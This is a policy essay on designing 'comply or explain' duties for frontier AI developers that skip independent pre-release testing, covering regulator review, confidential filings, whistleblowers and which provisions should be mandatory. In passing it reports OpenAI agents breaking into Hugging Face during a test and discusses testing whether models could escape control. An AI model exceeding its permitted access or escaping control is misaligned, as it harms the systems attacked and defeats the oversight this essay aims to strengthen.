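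A safety case written just before release would contain more evidence, and its reviewer would start by assuming that the system is unsafe. But if the developer can release the model even when the reviewer finds the argument unconvincing, the public gains only a warning. Letting the reviewer stop the release would mean that the developer needs approval, as an American nuclear plant does. Comply or explain can therefore cope with mistakes that a developer can undo, for example by withdrawing a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. If the harm is irreversible, an explanation protects people only if someone has the power to reject it before the release.

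## How could a duty to explain be designed for frontier AI developers?

Suppose a code of practice recommends four weeks of independent outside testing before any frontier model is released, and a developer releases a model on 1 March without it. The developer says that it had no time and that the model is similar to an earlier one, which outsiders tested in September. Its own engineers know that the two models score about the same on questions about biological weapons, but that the new one can carry on a cyberattack without human help for six hours, compared with two for the old one. The design of the duty to explain determines whether anyone outside the company learns about this difference and can act on it.

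### One release under five rules

Under plain disclosure, a developer publishes a report on the tests it ran and need not mention any it skipped. California's narrower duty helps a little. It requires developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a developer that used none would have to say so, but would not have to explain why.

If the rule requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, each developer's obligations depend on what it promised. A developer that promised outside testing for every "substantially new" model can decide that a particular model isn't substantially new. Even if it promised a test for every model, it can rewrite the promise and justify the change, as California's law allows. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise, "a requirement for transparency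 rather than regulatory control", which followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a stricter bill in 2024.

A public duty to explain closes that escape even if nobody reviews the answers, because the developer didn't write the code and can't amend it. The developer has to name the provision and publish its two reasons. Researchers then know that no outsider has tested the model and that the developer is relying on a comparison with the old one. They can ask what has changed, but the developer doesn't have to reply, so the six hours may stay secret. Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without any consequence is not meaningful oversight. An explanation that nobody has to review is weaker still, though a bank that reads it could decide to wait before buying.

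If a regulator can reject the reasons, the developer has to send evidence with them. The regulator compares the results for both models, sees the six hours and rejects the claim that the models are similar. It can then order the test and suspend the release until the test is finished.

Under a mandate, a developer may not release a model until outsiders have tested it, whatever reasons it has for skipping the test. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing before release and fine violators daily, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The essay *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes a defined safety standard, an independent audit against it, power to block releases that fail, and incident reporting afterwards. But a developer can comply with a loosely written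 mandate by hiring a friendly evaluator for a few days and giving it a restricted version of the model. Lawmakers would also have to specify how much access evaluators get and how independent they must be.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What outsiders learn | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain disclosure | Publish the tests it ran | Perhaps that no outsider took part | A penalty for silence or lies |
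| Self-written framework | Keep its promise or rewrite it | Whether it broke or changed a clear promise | A penalty for a broken promise |
| Public duty to explain, no review | Name the provision and give reasons | That the test is missing, and the stated reasons | Criticism, lost customers, or a penalty for silence or lies |
| Duty to explain to a regulator | Convince the regulator | The reasons and the decision, if published | An order to run the test, or a suspension |
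| Mandate | Have the model tested first | That a test took place | A penalty or a ban |

### What an adequate explanation contains

A developer that writes only "no time" has explained what happened but not why the release is safe, and one that writes only "similar" still needs to say in what respect. An adequate explanation needs six things, and the last three take the most work.

- The *provision*, by number, and how far the developer fell short of it. Two weeks of testing is a smaller departure than none.
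- The *reason*, specific enough for somebody to check.
- The *alternative measure* that limits the risk in the meantime.
- The *evidence* that the alternative works. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must argue for an outcome, not just report that the developer followed a process. "We ran all our internal tests" describes a process. The developer needs results that support the claim "this model can do no more damage than the old one".
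- The *end date*, and what the developer will do if the missing test turns up a problem.
- The *responsible officer*. The advocacy group ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would make each developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its framework. The same person could sign its explanations.

The British guidance on explanations covers most of this, but it doesn't call for test evidence or a named officer. An explanation that met all six requirements might begin like this:

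> We have not met Provision 12, which recommends four weeks of independent testing before release. Our evaluator cancelled on 3 February, and no other was free until March. The new model matches its predecessor on biology but can attack computer systems unaided for longer, so we do not rely on the September test for that risk. Until an outside test ends on 29 March, only 200 vetted customers can use the model, and we review what they do with it. If the test finds a higher risk than we expect, we will withdraw the model. Our chief safety officer approved this decision.

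The developer would attach the test results for the regulator. It would also have to drop the claim of similarity for cyberattacks, because it could not write down the evidence without mentioning the six hours. A dishonest developer could still omit the six hours, so someone needs access to the results.

### Before the release or after it

An explanation is most useful to a regulator before the release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would review frontier models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. If a developer had to give 30 days' notice that it would skip a four-week test, it could usually run the test in that time instead. A notice period at least as long as the test would therefore rule out most excuses about lack of time.

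If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people are using, waiting a month to replace it would leave those users with the flawed version. The rule could let developers release a repair at once and explain it within three days, as long as the new version changes nothing else.

The rule-maker must also decide what happens if the regulator hasn't answered by 1 March. A regulator too understaffed to reply would let every release through if silence counted as approval, and block every release if it counted as refusal. One compromise is to let the release go ahead unless the regulator has asked a question in writing, which would extend the deadline once, by two weeks.

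A duty to explain that starts at public release may start too late. ARI counts a developer's internal use of a model as deployment because a model can become dangerous before any customer has seen it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. If the duty applied only to public releases, the developer could have been running its new model inside the company since December without explaining anything.

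### A public version and a confidential one

Details of how the model attacks computer systems would help criminals, so the developer needs to file two versions of its explanation. The public version can give the provision, the reason, the alternative measure, the end date and the officer, while the regulator's version also includes the test results. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, California's expert report of November 2026 proposes that independent verifiers give state regulators their unredacted findings.

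A developer may keep details out of the public version of its explanation, but that version should give the same message as the regulator's. The developer can leave out which systems the model broke into, but it can't tell the public that the two models are "similar" while telling the regulator about the six hours. An evaluator who has read both versions could confirm in a sentence that the public one isn't misleading.

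Publication works better in one place than on a dozen company websites. ARI wants the federal regulator to publish every developer's framework in a public catalogue. The regulator could add each departure to the catalogue and list developers that filed nothing, as the EU's banking agency does with supervisors that don't respond.

### Who may challenge it

In this case, the most valuable challenger is an engineer who knows about the six hours. Under ARI's blueprint, a whistleblower's report can trigger a special examination of the developer. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's experts would extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Covering former employees matters because people often feel free to talk only after they leave.

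Researchers and rival developers should be able to object too. To keep rivals from using objections to slow each other down, the regulator's duty to reply could cover only objections that contain new evidence. The developer should be heard as well. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and the same arrangement would suit a disputed explanation.

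Evaluators know the most but are in the weakest position to complain. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. They may also need a developer's help to do their work. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model came from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack.

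California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Auditors would then have less reason to worry about displeasing a developer, and developers would find it harder to use the excuse that no suitable auditor was available, since they would no longer be responsible for finding one.

### When departures repeat

Developers should have to compare a new model with the last one that outsiders tested, not with its immediate predecessor, because small improvements add up. Suppose a developer releases a model in June without an outside test, explaining that it is similar to its March model, and does the same in September. Suppose also that each model is 10% better at cyberattacks than the last, a difference small enough to dismiss. After seven such releases, the newest model is nearly twice as good as the one that outsiders tested (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), though every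 explanation was true when the developer wrote it.

One missed test may also be bad luck, but three in a year suggest that the developer is choosing not to comply. The regulator could accept a lack of evaluators as an explanation once, require advance approval for a second departure from the same provision, and withdraw the option of explaining after a third. If a developer misses the end date for a departure, that should count as a new departure.

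If several developers repeatedly depart from a provision, the provision may instead need changing, perhaps because two weeks of testing would be enough. ARI would let the regulator relax technical requirements as safety science improves, but never in a way that reduces the public's safety margin. With that limit, explanations could lead to changes in how outsiders test models without gradually eliminating the tests.

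### Which provisions should be mandatory?

Whether developers should be allowed to explain why they haven't followed a provision, instead of having to comply, depends on how settled the practice is, whether the harm can be undone, and how easily someone can check what the developer did.

Schuett and colleagues point out that it is hard to draft a specific rule without knowing what adequate behaviour looks like. They cite American biosafety guidance, which is detailed enough to cover where laboratories should put sinks for hand-washing. Nobody could yet write rules that precise about testing a model for deception, so a mandate would lock in an early guess about how to do it.

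The option to explain instead of comply is harder to justify when harm could be irreversible. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk. A developer that plans to publish a model's files could never recall them, so it should not be allowed to offer an explanation in place of a required test.

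Who has to check a developer's claim depends mostly on how easy it is to check. If a developer says an evaluator tested its model, anyone can ask the evaluator, so a false claim would probably come out and a public explanation may be enough. But someone with access has to inspect a developer's protection against theft, whether the provision is optional or mandatory, because without checks a mandate is no better than an explanation.

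| Provision | Settled practice? | Reversible harm? | Easy to check? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee reviews safety twice a year | Fairly | Usually | Yes | Public explanation |
| Outside test of a model that stays on the developer's computers | The step is, the method isn't | Partly | Yes | Explanation that a regulator can reject |
| Outside test of a model whose files the developer will publish | The step is, the method isn't | No | Yes | Mandate |
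| Method of testing whether a model would escape control | No | No | No | Mandatory test, with the method explained before release |
| Ability to shut a model down in an emergency | Fairly | No | Yes, with a drill | Mandate |

These ratings are judgements, and the second row is the most borderline. Withdrawing the model prevents further cyberattacks but doesn't undo the harm from earlier ones. California's experts recommend making independent testing compulsory at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Their recommendations aren't binding until the legislature acts. Allowing a developer to explain instead of comply is defensible mainly where its alternative measure limits the damage, as a release to 200 vetted customers might.

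The case in the fourth row is the hardest, because the harm would be permanent and nobody knows the best precaution. A detailed mandate could lock in a poor test, and an explanation after release would come too late. The developer should have to test for escape and get the regulator to accept its method before release. If they disagree about whether a precaution is adequate, ARI would have the developer stop until somebody resolves the dispute.

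### Paperwork, delay and the regulator's stamp

Developers can fairly complain about paperwork, since the EU and several American states already ask them for documents. A duty to explain every small departure from a long code would produce boilerplate. The remedy is to require explanations from few companies and for few provisions. ARI's blueprint covers only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. For minor choices of method, signatories of the EU's code keep their justifications on file and show them to the AI Office on request. This takes little work, but the office has to know what to ask for. Duplicate requirements are harder to fix. ARI would let compliance with federal law satisfy state requirements that are no stricter, but Congress has not passed such a law.

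**Delay** may let a rival launch first. It may also deprive users of a model that is good at attacking software and could help them find their own weak points before criminals do. If the regulator rejects the explanation, the developer loses the four weeks the test takes and the time it spent arguing. But American developers already face government intervention. TechCentral describes the shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 as proof that Washington can switch off the most powerful models overnight. A developer might well prefer a regulator with written criteria and a deadline, if the regulator has enough staff to meet it.

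The most serious worry is that reading explanations will draw a regulator into **approving models**. If it accepts a developer's reasons for not complying and the model later helps to shut down a hospital, the developer will say that the government knew. Officials who fear this will reject every explanation. Close ties to developers may also lead officials to accept every explanation. Expertise is also scarce. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

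Part of the answer is to limit what the regulator decides. Rejecting a developer's explanation for skipping a test means only that the developer hasn't justified skipping it, not that the model is dangerous, and the remedy is to run the test. The law can add that accepting an explanation doesn't certify the model or reduce the developer's liability.

Anthropic's draft federal bill shows what can go wrong if the government may step in only when it can prove danger. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model only if it could foresee the model soon killing or badly hurting more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. A high bar makes sense for banning a model. In the invented case, though, the department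 might have to prove the danger without the test that could reveal it, so the developer would gain from having skipped the test. The bill's regular outside reviews would fill this gap only if one took place before the release. The government should therefore have to meet a much lower bar to order the missing test than to ban the model.

Some of the people running these companies would make approval a goal of regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in June for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models, modeled on the one that regulates aviation. Hassabis expects models would eventually have to pass his standards body's tests before release in the United States. If lawmakers want an approval requirement, they should enact it openly, with published criteria and a right of appeal.
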